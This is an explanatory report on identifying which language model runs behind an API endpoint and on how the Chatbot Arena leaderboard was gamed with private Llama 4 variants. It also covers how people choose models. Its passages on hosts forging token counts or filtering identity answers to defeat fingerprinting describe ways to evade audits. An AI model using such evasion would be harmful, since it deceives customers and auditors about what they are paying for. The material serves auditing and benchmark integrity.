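An auditor who finds that an endpoint isn't running the advertised model will usually want to know what it runs instead. The tests against reference weights cannot answer that, but a fingerprint sometimes can. Researchers use fingerprints for three tasks:

- **Naming** means working out which model is behind an endpoint that the auditor can question.
- **Verifying** means checking one claimed name, so the answer is only yes or no.
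- **Attributing** means deciding which model wrote a loose piece of text, such as the consultant's report, with no endpoint to question.

Attributing a single text to a model is the hardest task. An auditor with access to an endpoint can choose questions that models answer differently, ask them many times and compare the results with known models' answers. A reader with only a text has one sample, on a subject that someone else chose, written under an unknown system prompt and perhaps edited since. The text could have come from any model, several models or a person.

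### Eight crafted questions

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed LLMmap, the tool Zhang and colleagues used on shadow APIs, to name the model that produced a set of answers. They looked for questions that different models answer differently but that any one model answers consistently, whatever its system prompt or temperature.

Asking "Who created you?" helps identify a model, even though many models get the answer wrong. Phi-3-mini named GPT-4 as its identity while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly named Phi, so the mistake helps to tell the two apart. Requests for dangerous information are also useful because models refuse in characteristic words. The researchers also tried ethical questions and sentences that mix several languages. From about 50 candidate prompts, they selected eight that worked well together.

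They then trained a small neural network to recognise 42 models, most of them open-weight, from their answers. The training answers came from running each model under 75 combinations of system prompt, temperature and surrounding software, and the tests used prompts and settings the network had not encountered. The network identified the exact model 95.3% of the time from eight answers, and about 90% of the time from the first three.

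New models come out constantly, so a tool that needs retraining for each one soon goes out of date. A second version of LLMmap avoids retraining by storing a numerical signature for every known model and finding the closest match. When the researchers left a model out of training and added only its signature, this version identified it correctly 81.2% of the time. For most users, 81.2% is a better guide to LLMmap's accuracy than 95.3%.

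A host can also resist identification. When the researchers simulated a host that replaced its answers to questions about the model's identity and questions that provoke refusals, accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other kinds of question restored most of it.

### One-word answers

The crafted questions are unusual enough for a host to recognise. Bruckner used ordinary requests instead, such as for a random number, colour or city, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 most often gave 47 and Llama 3.3 most often gave 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over several numbers. Bruckner gave ten such tasks to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, for about $34 in total.

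To compare two models, Bruckner measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers, which can be written as

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the fractions of the first and second model's answers that are $a$, and the entropy $H$ measures how varied the answers are. The divergence is 0 if both models give each answer at the same rate and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model always returns 47 and the other returns 47 and 42 equally often, the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. Averaged over all tasks and languages, the typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models' answers.

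Bruckner's method is mainly for verifying a claimed model name. The auditor accepts the name if the distance from a reference is below a limit. A stricter limit rejects more genuine models but accepts fewer impostors. At the limit where the two error rates are equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 9.5% with 16 combinations, which take about 240 one-word requests.

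When the reference came from a different host of the same model, the chance that a genuine endpoint scored closer to it than an impostor fell from 97% to 88%. Picking the nearest known model gave the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Bruckner did not try to name exact models.

#### Forty everyday questions

Parikh showed that one-word answers to questions like "Name a smell" or "Name a poet" can also identify the exact model. Unusual answers were the most useful. Most models answer the smell question with something like "lavender", but a model that answers "petrichor" once is likely to do so again.

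For each candidate model $m$, Parikh adds up a score over the endpoint's answers:

$$S(m)=\sum_{i}\log\left(\frac{k_i+0.1}{r_i+V_i/10}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of earlier samples of the candidate's answer to the $i$-th question, $k_i$ is the number of those samples that match the endpoint's answer, and $V_i$ is one more than the number of different answers to that question across all the models. The 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling a model out. Suppose $V_i$ is 10 and one model answered "petrichor" in six of eight samples, while another did so in none of eight. The fractions are 6.1/9 and 0.1/9, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1.

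Among 94 models, one answer to each of ten questions identified the exact model 54.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 92.5% with 40 answers and 98.4% with 96. In a comparison of scoring methods on 66 of the questions, 40 answers identified the model 92% of the time with Parikh's score but only 65% with a Jensen–Shannon distance. The latter relies on estimates of how often a model gives each answer, and one answer per question is too few to make them.

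Parikh also tested a second host without knowing which model was which, and identified all ten models. Hidden system prompts lowered accuracy. With 31 questions asked twice each, accuracy on 14 models was 98% with no system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant" and 86% with a prompt that gave the model a made-up name. Other methods may be more fragile. Parikh cites an experiment on detecting cloned models from short structured answers, in which a one-sentence instruction about tone cut the detection score from 0.978 to 0.547.

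#### One long list of numbers

In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced many short requests with a single long one. They asked 51 models, in English, Chinese or Japanese, for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, chosen "by first instinct". Their classifier used how often each number appeared and patterns in the order, such as typical jumps from one number to the next.

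The classifier identified the exact model 92.7% of the time from one list, 96.1% from two and 97.4% from five. With the first 32 numbers of a list, accuracy was 50.3%. A standard statistical method reached 91.3% on the same data, so the classifier's elaborate design added little. However, Meng and colleagues did not control the system prompts or other settings when they collected the lists, and the test lists came from the same collection as the training lists, so accuracy on an unfamiliar host could be lower.

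### Telling near versions apart

| Study | Models | Answers collected | Accuracy | Near versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 42 | 8 answers to crafted questions | 95.3% exact model | Mostly separated, but weaker on a fine-tuned copy |
| Bruckner | 165 | 40 prompts, 15 or 30 times each | 59.5% family | Exact naming not tested |
| Parikh | 94 | 40 one-word answers | 92.5% exact model | Mostly separated; with 96 answers, all errors fall within a family |
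| Meng and colleagues | 51 | 1 list of 294 numbers | 92.7% exact model | Several pairs often confused |

These percentages average easy comparisons, such as Claude against Llama, with hard ones, such as a model against last year's version of itself. A dishonest seller may prefer to supply the older version, and the averages are much less reassuring about detecting that substitution.

From one list of numbers, the classifier built by Meng and colleagues mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8 of 14 cases and GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3 in 7 of 12. It mistook GPT-6 Astra for GPT-6.1 Sol in 6 of 11 cases and made the reverse mistake in 5 of 12. These samples are small. More data did not always help: given five lists at a time, the classifier always identified the right developer but still mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash 78% of the time. It rarely made the opposite mistake, possibly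 because it had trained on twice as many lists from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

LLMmap distinguished two versions of Phi-3-medium that accept inputs of different lengths. Its lowest accuracy was about 85%, for Llama 3 70B, which it often confused with Smaug, a copy that Abacus.AI had trained further.

Changing a setting can also make a model look like a different version. In Parikh's audit of OpenRouter, an endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2. Unlike the other hosts of Kimi K2.5, it answered without reasoning first. When Parikh switched reasoning off at those hosts, the three that returned usable answers also matched Kimi K2. The first endpoint was therefore probably running Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, although its fingerprint was also consistent with the older model.

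In another case from the audit, the endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 on Mistral's own API gave answers closest to those of a later release, Mistral Small 2603, on two of three runs. The company might have been serving the newer model under the old name, or a fixed hidden prompt of about 12 tokens might have changed the answers. The correct explanation could not be determined from the billed token counts either, because both releases count tokens in the same way.

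Similar answers can also suggest that one company built its model on another's. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it. Bruckner found that its answers were as close to those of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B as two halves of a single model's answers usually are, and Parikh found the same match using different questions. This is good evidence that the two models are closely related, but it doesn't show how they came to be related. Models can also be related even if their answers differ a lot. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, yet Bruckner found its answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's, presumably because Nvidia's further training changed them so much.

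### Attributing text without access to the model

Ordinary writing also differs from model to model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five models had written a text. The researchers trained it on 10,000 texts from each model and tested it on 1,000 more, all written in response to the same set of prompts. The classifier could even distinguish a Qwen model from the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, with 96.8% accuracy.

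Those conditions strongly favoured the classifier, which had a short list of candidate models, thousands of examples of each model's writing and unedited text to classify. In practice, a client with a year-old report has none of these advantages.

#### Rewriting and editing

*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) measured how much rewriting affects identification. It used a classifier based on word frequencies to identify which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk, first in its original form and then after different kinds of rewriting.

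| Text | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to evade detection | 46.9% |
| Rewritten in another style | 29.0% |

Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The same kind of classifier could still distinguish the rewritten passages from a set of human texts almost perfectly, though this might not hold for other human writing. A reader may therefore have strong evidence that a machine wrote a text but very little evidence of which model it was.

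One likely reason is that a paraphrasing program leaves its own writing patterns in the new version. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that paraphrasing both human and machine texts made them much harder to tell apart and shrank the gap between their average detection scores from 4.80 to 1.18. The study concludes that a paraphrase mostly reflects the paraphraser. It tested only whether a detector could distinguish machine text from human text, but if the same holds for individual models, a report that Claude drafted and GPT paraphrased would look more like GPT's work.

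Human editing causes a different problem because it mixes a person's habits with the model's. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts edited about 6,500 machine-written texts. Their edits made the texts harder to detect, whereas editing by a model did not make a text pass as human. The paper also cites work that found authorship identification methods do worse on text that a person and a model wrote together than on purely human text.

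#### Distillation and similar models

Attribution is also becoming harder because models increasingly write alike. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gave five leading models texts written by 34 models from 11 companies and asked them to name each text's author, without tools or a list of candidates. The three most accurate models attributed almost every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude.

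The study notes that these errors fit public reports of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This could easily pass on a writing style. But similar styles alone don't prove distillation, since they could also come from two companies training on similar text or rewarding similar answers.

Kimi K3 is much easier to recognise when the auditor can choose the question. In the experiment with lists of numbers, the classifier identified it correctly in 11 of 12 cases and never confused it with Claude. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because that classifier had trained on examples from Kimi K3, while the five detectors relied on general knowledge. Still, a model can apparently write essays like Claude's but choose numbers differently. A watermark could help when the auditor can't choose the question, but only if the developer had added one beforehand.

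### Anonymous preview models

Developers sometimes hide a model's identity. On August 20, 2026, a company that chose to remain anonymous released a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter. Its users did not know who was handling their data. They tried about 300 times to get the model to identify itself but got no credible answer.

Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, proposes a protocol for such cases that relies mainly on how a company has set up its model. It has four stages:

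1. The auditor uses web archives to recover what the platform listed about the model at launch. This matters because specifications change. Ox Alpha's preview accepted 1,048,576 tokens of text, and the finished model 1,310,720.
2. The auditor compares those details with the platform's catalogue. Of 422 entries, 48 had the same input limit as Ox Alpha, and six of those also had the same output limit. Matching the reasoning settings left only Ox Alpha itself and two entries in the GLM-5.3 line from the Chinese company Zhipu.
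3. The auditor sends the same short and long texts to the anonymous model and to each candidate, then compares the number of input tokens billed.
4. The auditor checks behaviour, such as error messages, knowledge of recent events and the ability to handle images or video.

The token comparison works because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If an endpoint adds a hidden prompt $s$ to a user's text $u$, and the tokenizer divides the two separately, the bill is $T(s)+T(u)$ tokens. For two endpoints with the same tokenizer, the difference is

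$$\big(T(s_1)+T(u)\big)-\big(T(s_2)+T(u)\big)=T(s_1)-T(s_2)$$

The user's text cancels out, so the difference in billed tokens should be the same for every text. Ox Alpha billed 75 more tokens than GLM-5.3 on both short and long texts. Testing only short questions would also have produced a false match with an unrelated model, Step 3.7 Flash, whose difference was a constant 75 on those questions but ranged from 69 to 77 on the full set of texts.

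On August 23, the evidence pointed to Ox Alpha being part of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line. Three days later, Zhipu announced that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had identified the company and the version line but had not predicted "Flash". This was the protocol's only full blind test against an official answer. Xi had not deposited the prediction publicly in advance, so the dated measurement files are the only record of that prediction.

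#### When the answer is "cannot attribute"

The protocol lets an auditor conclude "cannot attribute". For an earlier preview called Aurora, Xi had only the archived specifications, and Aurora's input limit of 128,000 tokens was too common to point to any one company. Xi suggested with low to medium confidence that Big Pickle, another preview, which had been anonymous for more than eight months, was GLM-5 or GLM-5.1. Xi could not run the token comparison because the platform did not provide usable token counts.

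Most classifiers cannot label a model as unknown. Parikh's method always picks one of 94 models, so it would identify a new model as the most similar one on that list. LLMmap has a separate check for unknown models, which was right about 82% of the time. An anonymous preview is often a new model, so a tool that must choose a known name will often misidentify it.

Xi also sent LLMmap's eight questions three times each to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. The wording changed between repeats in 14 of 16 cases, and the answers did not distinguish the two models. LLMmap's neural network learns to tolerate changes in wording, but Xi did not report training it on either model, so this is a weak test of LLMmap.

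The host reports the token counts, so it can forge them. In a controlled experiment, Xi disguised a Kimi model as GLM-5.3 by forging the counts, and the token comparison did not detect the substitution. The model's answers revealed the forgery because they included the names of Kimi and its developer, Moonshot. An auditor is safest with several kinds of evidence that a host would have to falsify separately.

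### When identical requests disagree

Fingerprints work only if a model's habits are stable from one day to the next. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, report a result that seems to challenge that stability. They used a language model as a judge to rank ten candidate solutions to a problem. They sent 100 requests, then sent exactly the same requests again at least a day later. Before collecting the data, they had preregistered a standard of 99 identical rankings, but they got 78.

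In a follow-up, the delay between repeats did not explain the disagreement, since repeats on the same day agreed 80.5% of the time and repeats on different days 80.0%. Four providers showed the same problem, with typical agreement ranging from 74% to 88%. On a server the researchers controlled, agreement was about 99% when the server was quiet and 89% when it was busy.

Those results are compatible with a fingerprint that is right 95% of the time. A ranking of ten solutions counts as different if only two swap places. In the original 100 repeats, the judge chose the same top solution 95 times and put 98.6% of pairs in the same order. A fingerprint combines many answers, so a few changes rarely alter the result. When Parikh retested 14 models up to three months later, their favourite answers were the same on 89% of questions.

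Random changes in a model's answers are a bigger problem when comparing similar versions. If two versions differ in only a handful of answers, these changes can easily hide the difference or create a false one. They also make any test that expects an exact repeat less reliable. An auditor can measure the problem by running the whole test several times on an endpoint known to be genuine, at busy and quiet times, before judging anyone else's endpoint.

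### What a flag means when substitution is rare

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 endpoints, 20 of which serve a substituted model, and the test is right 95% of the time on both kinds of endpoint. It will flag 19 of those 20 endpoints and 49 (5%) of the other 980. Only 19 of the 68 flagged endpoints, or 28%, serve a substituted model.

In general, if a share $b$ of endpoints is substituted, the test detects a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest ones, the probability that a flagged endpoint is substituted is

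$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

If a quarter of the endpoints were substituted, about 86% of the same test's flags would be correct. A flag on an unusually cheap reseller therefore deserves more weight than one on a well-known host. A pass is very reliable in the first example, since only one of the 932 endpoints that pass is substituted.

A second test of the 68 flagged endpoints would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. At the same accuracy, it would again flag about 18 of the 19 substituted endpoints, but only two or three of the 49 wrongly flagged ones. Repeating the same questions may not give independent errors, because if a hidden system prompt caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another.

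In Parikh's audit, four of 96 endpoints did not match their advertised model. One was the Gemma 4 model sold as Llama 4 Maverick, one was probably Kimi K2.5 with reasoning switched off, and two remained unresolved after several more runs. Parikh reported the Gemma case to the host and OpenRouter. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick but did not address the token counts. Within a week of the report, the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter's list.

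## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, eighteen months before the host served Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick, Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The score belonged to a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not offer for download. Customers who ran Meta's published weights or bought access, even from an honest host, got a different version, which ranked 32nd a week later.

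### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site calls each comparison a battle. Hiding the models' names stops a famous brand from influencing the vote.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

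$$P(i>j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. It then converts them to ratings on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. For models with ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the formula becomes

$$P(i>j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
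| 20 points | 52.9% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

A model rated 100 points above its opponent should still lose more than a third of their battles. Companies and journalists often call these ratings Elo scores, after the chess rating system the Arena first used.

The method can also compare models that have never been paired in a battle. Suppose A beats B in three battles out of four, and B beats C in two out of three. A is then three times as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C, so A is six times as strong as C and should beat it in six battles out of seven. This inference holds only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, the kinds of question stay the same, and a chain of battles connects every model to every other.

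### The version that scored 1417

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on April 5, 2025. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and attributed a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". The score put that version just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o.

Meta disclosed that a special version had earned the score, but readers could easily miss the disclosure. In the announcement, Meta didn't explain how this version differed from the downloadable Maverick. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers found fine print elsewhere in Meta's materials that described the version as "optimized for conversationality". Simon Willison, an independent researcher who follows new models closely, told The Verge that he had missed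 the small print and that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that earned it.

Real users cast the Chatbot Arena votes for Llama 4, but they were voting for a different model from the one Meta released. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter post from the time, went too far in calling the results "fake".

The Arena, then called LMArena, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the experimental version's answers in those battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena applied style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, the model fell from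 second place to fifth, so style accounted for part of its success.

By April 12, the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that many models' scores were close together, and noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fall of 30 places can therefore exaggerate the difference in quality. The fall was still serious for a developer who had chosen Maverick because it came second.

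A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to hosts that had not yet set the model up properly. Hosts do make such mistakes, but these mistakes can't explain the gap on the Arena, where Meta had supplied a different model.

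According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was on poor terms with Meta's leadership by then, but Meta's own announcement supports his claim about different models, at least for the Arena.

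### Twenty-seven private variants

At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. The researchers combined several data sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which develops competing models. They disclose that they began the study because the Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models to users too rarely.

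Companies could test unreleased models on the Arena under anonymous labels, much like the anonymous previews on OpenRouter. To identify the models' owners, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in March, shortly before the Llama 4 launch. Meta's total was 43 including the Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Without that ranking, Google had ten variants, the startup Reka one, and academic laboratories none.

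Models often name the wrong developer, so the counts may be slightly off. But LMArena's reply to the paper did not dispute them.

Private testing helps developers choose among the several candidate versions they usually finish with. But it also lets a company see all the scores, release the version with the highest and leave the others unpublished.

#### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1300. The measured ratings have a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds fall between 1290 and 1310. Any one variant has a 2.3% chance of measuring above 1320. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is $1-0.977^{27}$, or about 46%.

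If $\mu$ is the true rating, $\sigma$ the standard error and $n$ the number of variants, the expected value of the highest measured rating is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\mu+\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} n\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under the curve that lies below $z$. With 27 variants, the integral is about 2.0, so the best variant should score about 1320, with the extra 20 points due to luck alone. Two variants would give about 6 extra points, ten about 15 and fifty about 22, so most of the gain comes from the first few variants.

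Luck of this size raises the predicted win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to only 53%. It can still change a model's rank, because many models have similar ratings. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

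The paper's simulations give larger gains but are less convincing. The main text reports that testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, while a summary of the same section still reports about 100 points from testing only ten. Any such figure depends on how much the simulated variants differ, as LMArena pointed out, and the researchers had to choose that spread.

### The Arena's defence of private testing

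LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. This is correct, since the copies were identical. But a company can gain from choosing its best score even when the scores differ only by noise. If Cohere could have published either result, it would presumably have published the higher one, 1069.

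Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, either. The intervals for the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B also overlap slightly. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

LMArena put the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, so the two sides agree that the effect exists. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Against evenly matched opponents and without ties, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high. Ties would reduce that figure somewhat. With only 1,200 votes per variant, the standard error would be about 10 points, as in the example with 27 variants.

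#### Fresh votes after release

According to LMArena, the bias disappears as users vote on the released model, because those votes played no part in choosing it. If a variant gained 20 points by luck from 1,200 votes, and the Arena pools old and new votes, the excess falls to about 7.5 points after 2,000 new votes and about 2 after 10,000. That largely solves the problem for people who check the ranking months later, but many see the score when the company announces it on launch day.

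Fresh votes don't remove a real advantage with the Arena's voters. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15^2+10^2}$, or about 18, and the highest should be about 36 points above the average. On average, about 25 of those points are real, and further voting removes only the 11 that are luck.

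LMArena regards real gains as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument holds if customers get the winning model and want the same things as the voters. Llama 4 did not meet the first condition, because customers could not download the experimental Maverick that voters had rated. More votes would only have measured more precisely how well voters liked that version.

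#### One policy for every company

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. Its policy on unreleased models, published in March 2024, let any developer submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

This is a good answer to the charge that the Arena turned smaller companies away, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives no example of a refusal. But Cohere had tested no private variants before the researchers began their experiments. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the old policy had not made this clear. Even a clear rule would not help a university laboratory that trains one model a year, because it has no variants to choose between.

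LMArena had also said that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this ignored the main problem, which was that companies could see the scores before choosing which model to release. Willison wanted each top score to come with a note giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones, so that readers could estimate how much of a lead might be luck.

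LMArena also said in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The 1417 score is hard to reconcile with that rule.

### Unequal battles and silent removals

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared in far more battles than others. On its busiest day in their sample, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of all battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka. Over the longer period, Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

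LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. Extra battles make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more questions and votes to learn from, but they don't by themselves raise the rating.

Removing old models can directly affect the ratings. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in battles, though the official list of retired models had only 47. Retirement affected 89% of fully open-source models and 88% of open-weight ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

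A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions users asked while it was active, but the questions users ask change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but left the Arena early would have had little chance to benefit from that rise.

To show how this can distort the ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two types of task. One model, for example, beat another 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. Early battles mostly used the first type, and later ones mostly used the second. Retiring one model halfway through produced a different ranking from keeping all four, and even changed the positions of models that stayed. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation can't show how often this happens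 on the real site.

### Training on the Arena's questions

A company that serves its own model through an API sees every question the Arena sends to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers must use public data or ask the Arena for 20% of the data from their models' battles. This difference in access matters because some prompts recur. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

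To estimate the value of the data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
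|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score fell slightly. Training on Arena data therefore made the model much better at Arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge.

The researchers describe the change in win rate as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the figure does not apply to the live ranking. The objection is fair, although rankings on ArenaHard have closely matched those on the Arena. The experiment shows that a company with access to the data would have had a good reason to train its models to win on the Arena, but it doesn't show that any company did so.

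### Arena's business and rules in 2026

LMArena shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, saying it had outgrown the "LM", which stood for language models. It now has separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, documents, vision, images, video and agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A model may rank differently on each leaderboard. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

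The research project has also become a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025, then $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

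Arena makes its money by selling detailed evaluations to businesses and to the developers whose models it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put its June sales at an annual rate of $100 million. Arena therefore has a commercial reason to keep large developers happy. Outsiders can check part of its work, because it publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its data.

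The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), date from April 30, 2026. They adopt some of the recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but not the main one.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena shares the results privately with the developer |
| Set a limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, subject to Arena's capacity |
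| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Give priority to pairs whose ranking is uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new or leading models |
| List every model removed | A public list of models retired from battles |

A developer can still test 27 variants, withdraw any of them and release the one with the highest score. If a released model was tested anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected "enough fresh votes". In 2025, LMArena promised a similar label with a specific threshold of 2,000 votes, but only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel.

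Arena also says that it reweights votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for a model that appears too often, but a retired model still has no votes on questions that users began asking later.

Arena's rules now address the kind of mismatch that occurred with Llama 4 more directly. A company that wants a score for a model available early only on Arena must confirm in writing that it intends to release that same model. The public release must follow within two weeks. If the released model is different, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

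The rules don't explain how Arena would detect a difference. Arena can run an open-weight model's published weights and collect new votes, as it did with Maverick in April 2025. For a proprietary model, it depends much more on the developer's written assurance.

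## Choosing a model for a particular job

Even if customers get the same model that a leaderboard tested, it may be the wrong choice for a particular customer. A ranking combines results from many tasks, and the customer may need only one of them. The ranking may also leave out things the customer cares about, such as price or speed.

### How people choose

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their use. They generally trusted colleagues more than independent testers, and independent testers more than the companies that sell the models. Seven also tried models themselves, and some stopped looking once they found one that was good enough.

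Five of the eight interviewees knew little or nothing about leaderboards. The paper concludes that all eight distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough guide. That is hard to reconcile with its other results, since only three described using a leaderboard to narrow their options and one said they had never checked one. Seven wanted leaderboards to show costs, and five wanted separate scores for different tasks. All eight preferred rankings based on people's votes to rankings based on fixed tests. One said of a well-known test, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%". The researchers recruited the interviewees, six of them students, through one Canadian university and personal referrals, so the counts can't show how common these habits are.

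Staff in Amsterdam's city government had similar trouble with test scores. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. The staff struggled to relate a score to their own use of a model, and even the technical staff did not know the common benchmarks. They also said that raw scores would tempt them to choose the highest-scoring model, even if another did the job equally well and suited the city's other aims better.

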